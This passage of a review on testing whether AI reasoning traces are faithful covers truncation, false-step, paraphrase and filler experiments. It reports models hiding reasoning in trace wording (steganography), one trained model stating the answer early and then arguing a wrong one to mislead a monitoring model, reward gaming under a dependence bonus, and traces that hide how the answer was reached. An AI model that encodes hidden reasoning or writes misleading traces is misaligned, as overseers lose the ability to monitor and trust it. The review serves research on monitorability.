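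| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A model's answer can depend little on its reasoning trace for one question and heavily on it for the next, so a single truncation score for the model would average over both cases.

Forced answers can also make a model look more dependent on its trace than it is. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's internal activity. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the trace went on, but the forced answers did not improve. The network contained information about the final answer that the model did not produce when forced to answer. They suspect this is because the prompt that interrupts the trace is unlike anything the model would normally write. However, the information a probe detects may play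 no part in the model's answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Across seven benchmarks, the models often committed to an answer internally at a different point from where the answer appeared in the text. Most often, they went on reasoning after they had committed.

### Training models to depend on their traces

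Researchers now use truncation scores to judge methods meant to make traces more faithful, but they don't all calculate the same score. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measures whether the answer at each cut is correct, not whether it matches the final answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer at every cut, the original score is 0 but this version is 1, which would normally mean that the model needs its whole trace.

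The CASE method of Wang and colleagues has two parts. They first fine-tune a model on examples in which the answer follows the trace, even when the trace is wrong or the question contains a misleading hint. Then, while the model is writing its answer, they block its direct access to the question, leaving only the trace and the answer options. On ARC Easy, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Version | Truncation score | Accuracy |
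|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.029 | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.037 | 94.6% |
| Blocked question only | 0.266 | 93.4% |
| Both | 0.281 | 94.4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from blocking the question. When Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning but deleted the question from the prompt instead of blocking it, the score was only 0.066. Deletion leaves the model with less information than blocking, which still lets the network use the question while processing the trace. Missing information therefore cannot explain the higher score from blocking, even though a model without the question has little besides the trace to go on. Perhaps blocking also disturbs the network in a way that makes incomplete traces harder to use. Scores for Atari maps similarly depended on whether researchers hid pixels with black or with noise.

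Another experiment used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. As Wang and colleagues blocked more of each question, from none of it to all of it, the truncation score rose from 0.222 to 0.739, so by this measure the model became much more faithful. They also kept the trace fixed and substituted a different question, which should not change an answer that depends only on the trace. The share of answers that changed rose from 22.6% to 65.0%, so the model became much less faithful by this test.

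Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, went further and made truncation part of the training reward. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependent)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dependent" is 1 if cutting the trace partway would have changed the decision. A right decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the trace and 1 if it did not.

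Before this training, cutting the trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the whole trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. These figures don't measure only dependence on the reasoning's content, because the model almost always spoke when it had no reasoning, and any disruption to the trace made speaking more likely. Mendi and Bent therefore used the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, to estimate how much the content of the first half mattered.

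Three training runs with the bonus for dependence gave differences of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. None of these differences exceeded the untrained model's 12.6 points, and the bonus did not improve the decisions either. Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace, whatever the trace contained.

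A model could also exploit the reward by arguing for the wrong decision in the first half of its trace and reversing itself in the second. This would earn 1.3, while a trace that reasoned steadily towards the right decision would earn 1. Mendi and Bent do not report that their model did this.

After such training, a changed answer still shows that the output depends in some way on the missing text. But it is weaker evidence that the model reasons through its trace, because the training rewards anything that makes the answer change. A model is less likely to accidentally pass a test that was not used in training, such as the comparison with filler.

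## Putting a false step into a reasoning trace

A corruption test puts a false statement into a trace to see whether the model follows it. In the 2023 version, Lanham and colleagues chose one sentence of a trace and had a language model write a mistaken version of it. They kept everything before that sentence, dropped everything after it, and let the original model continue from the mistake. They then asked for an answer and checked whether it had changed.

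In the television problem, the false sentence gave the share of television owners with at least four sets as 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, did not find it among the options, and chose (C), 4.67%.

The scores, calculated as for truncation, were 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.23 on HellaSwag, 0.21 on MMLU, 0.20 on TruthfulQA, 0.15 on OpenBookQA, 0.11 on ARC Challenge and 0.07 on ARC Easy. The order is almost the same as for truncation, but each score is 0.05 to 0.11 higher. Part of that increase may be noise, because the model samples its continuation with some randomness and can reach a new answer even without a false step.

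Other features of the test lower the scores. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. If a "mistaken" sentence is true, it gives the model no reason to change its answer. The answer options can also hide an effect. Lanham and colleagues observed that a model whose result is not on the list often picks the closest option, and they cite the television problem as an example. But the closest option to 6% is (D), 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen (D), the test would have recorded no change, even though the false step had changed the model's result to 6%.

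*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the test to compare three ways of prompting a model. The first asked for an ordinary trace. The second asked the model to break the question into smaller questions and answer them all in one text. In the third, the model answered each smaller question separately, without seeing the original question.

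| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score (out of 100) | Answers changed by a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| Smaller questions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Smaller questions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that breaking questions up makes the reasoning more faithful. But in the middle row, the share of changed answers tripled compared with the ordinary trace, while the truncation score hardly moved. The increase in changed answers could mean that the model relied more on its text. It could also mean that the model relied on the text about as much as before but corrected fewer mistakes, because a list of questions and answers makes it harder to go back and correct a step.

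### What an unchanged answer can hide

A model will keep its answer if it never uses the false step, but also if it detects and corrects the mistake, which requires close attention to the trace. A test that only counts changed answers gives both cases the same score.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in correct solutions to maths problems, had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue from there, and read the results by hand. When a model still reached the right answer, they called the recovery faithful if the continuation mentioned the error and unfaithful if it did not.

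All three models recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1, but the overall recovery rate doesn't show how they differed. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more recoveries that mentioned the error and fewer silent ones. For the other two models, nearly all the increase was in silent recoveries.

Some later work still counts every recovery as a failure. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent, here meaning a language model set up to carry out tasks in several steps. Khanzadeh reversed the first step of the agent's reasoning, let it continue, and had a second model rate the similarity S of the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − S, and an answer that stays nearly the same counts as a violation.

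The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, and its final answer was almost identical to the original (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh writes that the agent often identifies the contradiction and returns to its first answer, and describes this as good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. But an agent that identifies a contradiction in its text has used the text. The agent would have scored better if it had accepted the false premise and denied human influence on the climate.

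The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The description of the experiment mentions 500 queries, but the discussion gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 traces. The rates for the three subjects cannot come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, for a total of at least 35 across those two subjects.

### Bypass, self-correction and error propagation

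In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) built a corruption test that separates these outcomes. They call a trace load-bearing if its content constrains the answer and decorative if it does not. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They used questions from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and kept only the 7,691 traces that had at least three steps and led to the right answer.

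Jia and Mu replaced one step in each trace with a false one, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then deleted the rest and forced the model to continue from the false step. They prefer this to showing the model the whole altered trace and asking for an answer in a new turn, because that would encourage it to solve the problem from scratch. But the model can still see the question while it continues, so it can work from the question instead of the altered trace.

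There were seven kinds of false step. The table shows how often each one led to a wrong answer.

| False step | What it does | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Alters a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Operation swap | Alters an operator, such as + to − | 2.6% | – | – |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer as certain | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the right answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
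| Reversed logic | Reverses a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a fact | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Jia and Mu illustrate the possible outcomes with a shopper who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The original step adds 5 and 3 to get 8. In the false step, she buys 7, for a total of 12. If the model continues with 8 apples without mentioning the error, this is silent bypass. If it notes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, and recalculates the total, this is self-correction. If it continues with 12 apples, this is error propagation.

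Across 21,238 continuations, Gemma gave these results:

| Collection | Accuracy before the change | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Counting changed answers would have given only the last column. Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answers come to depend on the trace as questions get harder for the model. It answers easy questions correctly regardless of what the trace contains, but on hard ones an error in the trace tends to lead it to a wrong answer.

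They also checked whether the false step caused the wrong answers or only preceded them. In all three collections, continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the words and numbers found only in the false step than continuations that bypassed it. On GSM8K, for example, the shares were 37.6% and 27.4%. The difference is consistent with the false step causing the wrong answers, but it is modest, and even a model that bypasses a false step may repeat parts of it.

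### Difficulty and type of error

GSM8K was the easiest collection and also the only one with numerical errors, so its low rate of error propagation could be due to the easier problems or the type of error. To separate these explanations, Jia and Mu reworded the five verbal errors to assert wrong numbers and put them into GSM8K traces. They also put numerical errors into some of the harder tasks. The clearest comparison uses multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

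| Error propagation | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error propagated more on the harder task. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, using difficulty and error type to predict whether an error would propagate. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the improvement in fit and error type for 0.8%.

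The table shows that the type of error matters more than those percentages suggest. In multistep arithmetic, changing from a verbal to a numerical error raised the rate by 45.9 points. For verbal errors, changing from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic raised it by only 12.1 points. The regression treats multistep arithmetic as a separate, hardest level of difficulty, and that level contains only numerical errors, so it attributes their extra effect to difficulty. Difficulty still accounts for 97.1% if multistep arithmetic is grouped with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, but such shares also depend on how many continuations of each kind the researchers included.

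A more natural reading is that an error does the most damage when it corrupts a calculation the model still needs. In two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical errors propagated slightly less often than verbal ones. The size of the numerical error made little difference. In multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and doubling it and adding 3 did so 64.5% of the time.

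Jia and Mu regard a comparison between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence. The subjects all use the same four-option format and were tested with the same kinds of false step. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where accuracy was 36%, it was 52.2%.

Guessing may explain part of this trend. Suppose the model knows the answers to some questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An accuracy of 36% would mean it knew about 15% of the answers and guessed another 21% correctly, so nearly three fifths of its right answers would be lucky guesses. In psychology, that share would be under 3%. Jia and Mu kept only right answers, and a model that guessed correctly has no knowledge to help it recover from a false step. The trace influences the answer in such cases, but the original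 answer may have had little reasoning behind it.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where errors propagated in 12.4% of continuations on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. The test of verbal errors in Llama's GSM8K traces failed because 97.7% of the continuations were empty. The model took the confident false statement as the final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu classed the empty continuations as error propagation but left them out of their main results.

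A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained to write long reasoning traces. Errors propagated in 5.1% of its continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard rates are far below Gemma's, although the model's original accuracy was lower than Gemma's on every collection. The judge recorded self-correction in 10.9%, 46.0% and 42.3% of continuations, respectively. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the model to check its work routinely. But they put the false steps into the solution the model writes after its long trace, not into the trace itself. If the unaltered trace remained in the prompt, the model could have found the correct working there.

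### Early and late steps

False steps did less harm when they came later in the trace. With Gemma, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when the false step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. This is partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the model's confidence instead of its final answer. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and asked for the answer at once. If L is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, their measure is

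100 × (L before − L after) / |L before|

A gap that shrinks from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75, and a gap that grows from 4 to 6 gives −50. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on a set of logic puzzles that it answered with 99% accuracy, so damaging its trace made it more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues report that corrupting a step has the most effect 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, and suggest that the steps after this "reasoning horizon" could be cut. But they tested three models on three tasks, and only three of the nine peaks in their results table fall in that range. The others lie between 63% and 100%. On the logic puzzles, the effect peaks at the last step for two of the three models, so there are no later steps to cut.

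The design also mixes corruption with truncation, since nothing follows the false step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect at one step may mean that the model does not need the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. Their result does not contradict Jia and Mu's finding that early errors do more harm. Jia and Mu let the model continue after the error, so an early error can affect more of the later steps than a late one can. When the trace is cut off at the false step, a late error may be the last thing the model reads before it answers.

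### How the judge's instructions changed the results

Jia and Mu could identify error propagation from the final answer, but they had to examine the continuation to separate bypass from self-correction. They first used a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction, which gave a bypass rate of 41% on GSM8K. When they then used a language model, Claude Haiku, as a judge, the rate rose to 94.5%.

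To test how much the judge's labels depended on its instructions, they gave it four prompts for the 15,336 continuations that had not ended in error propagation. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, so the model appeared to correct itself almost always or hardly ever, depending on the prompt.

The same response can count as bypass under Jia and Mu's definition and as self-correction under their original prompt for the judge. In one example, the false step states that "not true" evaluates to true, and the model continues its calculation with the correct value, false, without comment. Under the definition, this is bypass, because the text shows no sign that the model noticed the claim. But the prompt instructed the judge to count a silent return to the correct values as self-correction. Read literally, that instruction could also make the apple example of bypass count as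 self-correction.

The figure for error propagation stayed the same under all four prompts because, before asking the judge again, Jia and Mu set aside the continuations they had identified as error propagation. The constant figure therefore doesn't show whether those identifications were correct.

As a check, two people independently labelled 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed on 97.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They always agreed on whether a continuation was a case of error propagation.

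The readers' labels matched the published ones in 76.0% of cases, and in 96.2% when they only had to separate error propagation from everything else. Of the 119 continuations published as self-correction, the readers classed 86 as bypass, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Jia and Mu had deliberately included many disputed cases, so the overall error rate should be lower than in this sample, but the 36.3% rate of self-correction on MMLU is probably too high. Labels from the prompt that required the clearest evidence of correction matched the human labels best, at 84%, compared with 63% for the original prompt.

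The readers also found errors in the figures that the judge did not cause. In a sample of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these, the program that extracted the answers had taken a stray letter "A" in the text as the model's choice. In a small random sample, the readers found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, where the published labels marked 11. They found it in 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order of the three collections stays the same, but the samples are so small that the difference between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard could easily be chance. Multistep arithmetic should not have this problem, because its answers are whole numbers that the program compares directly.

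### Corrections that never appear in the trace

The readers' agreement shows that people can apply Jia and Mu's definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that a model ignored every false step it didn't mention. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models often detect such errors internally.

Researchers began the traces of four reasoning models with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the models finish the trace and write an answer. In one case the trace concluded that the result was $20, but the answer gave the correct $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected the error only in the answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, and explicitly corrected it in under 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its trace 42.7% of the time and only in its answer 20.1% of the time.

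The silent recoveries continued when Phan and colleagues used new problems and hid the question, which they did to test whether the models had memorized the answers or solved the problem again from the question. They also measured how the models' internal activity while writing a correct answer differed between sound and corrupted traces. When they added the average difference to the activity of models looking for errors in other texts, the models found more errors. This suggests that the models contain a usable signal that something is wrong, but it does not prove that the signal caused every silent recovery.

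If Phan and colleagues are right, then in some of the cases Jia and Mu call bypass, the model corrected the false step without writing the correction down, rather than ignoring its trace. The trace would still mislead a reader, who would see a $20 conclusion and no explanation for the different final answer.

Specifying in advance what result should follow each kind of response can remove part of this uncertainty. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted steps that restated the answer options under the wrong letters, so that A became B, B became C and so on. If a model openly corrects the step, it should keep its original conclusion. If it follows the step, its conclusion should move to the new letter. Either result counts as faithful, but keeping the original letter without correcting the step does not. On graduate-level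 science questions, the average pass rates of six models ranged from about 34% to 55%.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, also try not to penalize models for openly correcting an error. They gave 12 reasoning models flawed arguments on tasks from mathematics to legal decisions, and counted an output as faithful only if its text was consistent. A model could reject the flawed argument if it explained what was wrong with it. By their measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the text changed position without explanation.

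But Han and colleagues add a second requirement, that the inserted argument change the conclusion of either the model's reasoning or its answer. A model that points out the flaw, explains it and returns to its original conclusion meets the first requirement but fails the second, so the benchmark marks it as unfaithful. They report that the second requirement caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, but it most heavily penalizes the models that are best at rejecting bad arguments.

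## Rewording a reasoning trace or replacing it with filler

If cutting or corrupting a trace changes the answer, the model depends on the trace, but perhaps not on its stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues considered two other ways a trace could make a model more accurate.

The wording of a reasoning trace may carry hidden information. A model might write "so" when its calculations point towards one answer and "therefore" when they point towards another, then use the difference later, while a reader sees two words with the same meaning. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, or steganography. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings could produce it if raters reward right answers but dislike long traces or some of their content.

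The other possibility is that extra tokens help regardless of their content. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer text gives it more positions at which to process the question before it answers. If this were the only benefit, a row of dots would help as much as a reasoning trace.

### Rewording the opening

In the 2023 paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues had one language model reword the opening of another's reasoning trace, starting with the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The rewording model did not see the question, so it was unlikely to steer the text towards a correct answer. The original model then continued the trace from the reworded opening and answered the question. The researchers compared its accuracy with and without the rewording.

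They reworded only the opening of the trace because a fully reworded trace would usually still contain the answer, and the model could just repeat it.

Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the question sets, however much of the reasoning trace they reworded. They conclude that the information that makes traces useful is unlikely to be in the phrasing.

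The rewording did not always preserve the meaning. In the published example, a trace about light and sound ends by choosing (C), while the reworded version omits the choice and ends with a remark about how much the two differ. Losses like this should lower accuracy, so they cannot explain why it held up.

Other features of the design make the test easier to pass. The model writes the rest of the trace itself, so if it can work out the hidden information again from the question, it can put the code back into later sentences. The test also compares average accuracy, so it would show no effect if rewording turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

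### When an unchanged result is informative

Moving the bricks in Breakout and paraphrasing a reasoning trace both keep the concept of interest and change its form. If the favourable explanation is right, the tunnel's saliency and the model's accuracy should not change. But the Breakout experiment started from a frame in which the tunnel was bright in the saliency map, so the researchers already had evidence that the agent's output depended on that region. The paraphrase test starts without evidence that the model's answer depends on its trace, so a model that ignores its trace will also pass.

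The table shows how each intervention should affect the answers of four idealised models. Real models may combine several of these patterns.

| What the model uses | Trace cut short | False step | Reworded | Replaced with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| What the steps state | Changed | Changed | Same | Changed |
| A code in the wording | Changed | Perhaps changed | Changed | Changed |
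| Only the number of tokens | Changed | Same | Same | Same |

Three of the four models pass the paraphrase test. But unless other tests have shown that the content of the trace matters, passing does not support the claim that a model uses its stated reasoning.

On ARC Easy, where the truncation score was 0.02, the trace raised accuracy by only 0.77 points. Even if that entire gain came from a code in the trace's wording and rewording destroyed it, accuracy would have fallen by less than a point. On AQuA, where the truncation score was 0.44, destroying such a code could have erased the 15-point gain from the trace. The trace raised accuracy by no more than 4.4 points on any of the other six collections, so the evidence for the 2023 conclusion comes mostly from AQuA.

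### Training models on reworded traces

Reinforcement learning could make hidden codes more likely, because it rewards a model for right answers, whatever text it writes to reach them. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes a paraphrase test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained this way.

In exploratory experiments, the researchers reworded each paragraph as the model wrote it, but this seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, by 7%, even when nothing was reworded. If accuracy had fallen after rewording, the researchers could not have told whether the model was distracted or had lost a code hidden in its original wording.

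They therefore trained one copy of the base model, the network before it learned to reason, on reworded traces and another copy on the originals. The originals were 10,000 traces that had led to correct answers in maths, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them in a standard style. If the originals worked because of a code, the copy trained on reworded traces should have done worse, but the two copies' accuracy on MATH was very close.

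Unlike the ARC Easy experiment, this one also tested copies that learned to leave the trace empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. These copies did poorly, so the reasoning text mattered. That makes the similar results for original and reworded traces more informative.

The published examples show that the rewording changed more than style. In one, the original trace correctly calculates the cosecant of 330° as −2, then double-checks it. The reworded trace reaches −2 and continues, "This is wrong." The copy trained on such text also called correct steps wrong. Accuracy held up surprisingly well despite these errors, which makes it less likely that success depended on exact wording.

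A code in a reasoning trace can survive paraphrasing if the paraphraser always replaces a word in the same way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded a model for right answers and penalised it when its trace also led another model to the right answer. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write a cue word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It used the cue to retrieve its first answer, while the wrong argument misled the other model. If a paraphraser replaced every "wait" with "this is wrong", the new phrase could serve as the same cue. Anthropic acknowledges that reversible rewording could preserve a code, and tried to reduce the risk by adding randomness and fixed rules of style.

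*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out other problems. The copy trained on the original traces may never learn the code, in which case both copies do equally well. The copies could also perform differently because the paraphraser dropped useful steps or wrote text that is harder to learn from.

They also trained a model to track coin flips in code, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers did little to help a model that did not know the code use these traces. One also rewarded for closing the gap between the two models nearly eliminated that gap. Ordinary rewording may therefore leave much of a code in place. If rewording removed only a fifth of the code's benefit, a one-point fall in accuracy would mean that the code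 was worth five points.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and again on Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b* (2026), part of an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, gives nearly identical maths accuracy, about 86.4%, for training on original and reworded traces. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning.

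Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The card's table of contents lists other tests of how easily people can monitor the reasoning, but no section on encoded content. Although jargon is not encoded content, a paraphrase test becomes more useful as reasoning text gets harder to read.

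Deliberate attempts to make models hide their reasoning suggest that this is difficult. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) prompted 34 models to hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text, and they did worse than with meaningless filler. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide reasoning less easily than they learn to hide a message or to reason in openly garbled text. The 2023 paraphrase result has therefore held up so far, though the evidence from newer models comes mainly from Claude models solving maths problems.

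### Dots instead of reasoning

To find out whether extra tokens help by themselves, Lanham and colleagues replaced the traces with rows of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest of the 100 traces for each question. Accuracy did not rise, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had not seen such text in training.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained nothing from filler, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. Some larger models have since been found to benefit from it.

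In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had models solve small systems of equations without writing any reasoning. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason, improved from 31% to 46%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

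Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped about equally as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the idea that the network uses the filler positions for computation about the question. These models process text from left to right, so computation at positions before the question cannot depend on it.

Brauer and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the network. At each filler position, they translated the network's internal activity into the tokens it most resembled. In problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the first two numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

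A network can contain information that it does not use, so the researchers also tested whether changing the network's activity changed its answers. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied the activity at 100 dots from one question to the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both questions, so the information was in the network's activity and not in the text.

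Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on two kinds of calculation, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Some of the results were:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
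| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler themselves for that model, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced the figure.

Such changes can have causes other than extra calculation. In one multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading the question, so the network cannot have been working on the question at those positions. The choice of filler can also change the result. With Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals reduced multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero because the model switched from short answers to long ones.

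Filler can also help a model with a task that its output does not reveal. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so in 44.5% of those cases with filler and 33.5% without, and filler did not reduce its accuracy on the other products. The hidden task was easy, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, but nothing in the filler showed that the model was doing it.

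Results on more ordinary questions conflict. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, mostly for smaller open models. That figure comes from the best of several kinds and lengths of filler, so a typical choice would gain less. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that filler has practically no effect across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question modestly helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models.

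The 2023 finding that filler does not help therefore no longer holds for all language models, because some newer ones gain from it, mainly on artificial problems. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both usually showed the model solved examples containing filler, while the prompt printed in the 2023 study contains no such examples. But the broader conclusion that extra tokens alone do not explain why reasoning traces help still looks right. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning, and Anthropic's model did poorly when it counted to 3,000 instead of writing out its reasoning.

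These results also complicate the truncation test, because cutting a trace removes token positions as well as content, and a changed answer might partly reflect the lost positions. Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to answer two questions in a row, with a separate trace for each. Deleting the first trace reduced accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy. Comparing against filler of the same length, as Mendi and Bent did, helps separate the effect of losing positions from the effect of losing content.

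### Self-reports when only the framing changes

The paraphrase test changes a reasoning trace's wording but keeps its meaning. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) did nearly the reverse, changing the meaning of the surrounding text while keeping the task the same. The study tested models' reports about their own state, not their reasoning traces.

Four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they had to describe their current "processing state" and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing strain and restoring a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the models instead had a tool for checking the system's status.

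The table shows the average change in the rating from the call that used the tool to the next one.

| Model | Relief tool | Status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across all uses of the relief tool, ratings fell by 1.17 points, although the task remained impossible. The control matters because models might use a tool when their ratings are unusually high, and those ratings might have fallen anyway. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant. Its ratings were already about 2, so they had little room to fall.

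The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. Ratings still fell by 1.29 points when Szeider kept the description but made the returned message neutral. An instruction to ignore such language did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what fitted a story about relief while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, and they may have reported that change accurately, as when a patient feels less pain after a sugar pill. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

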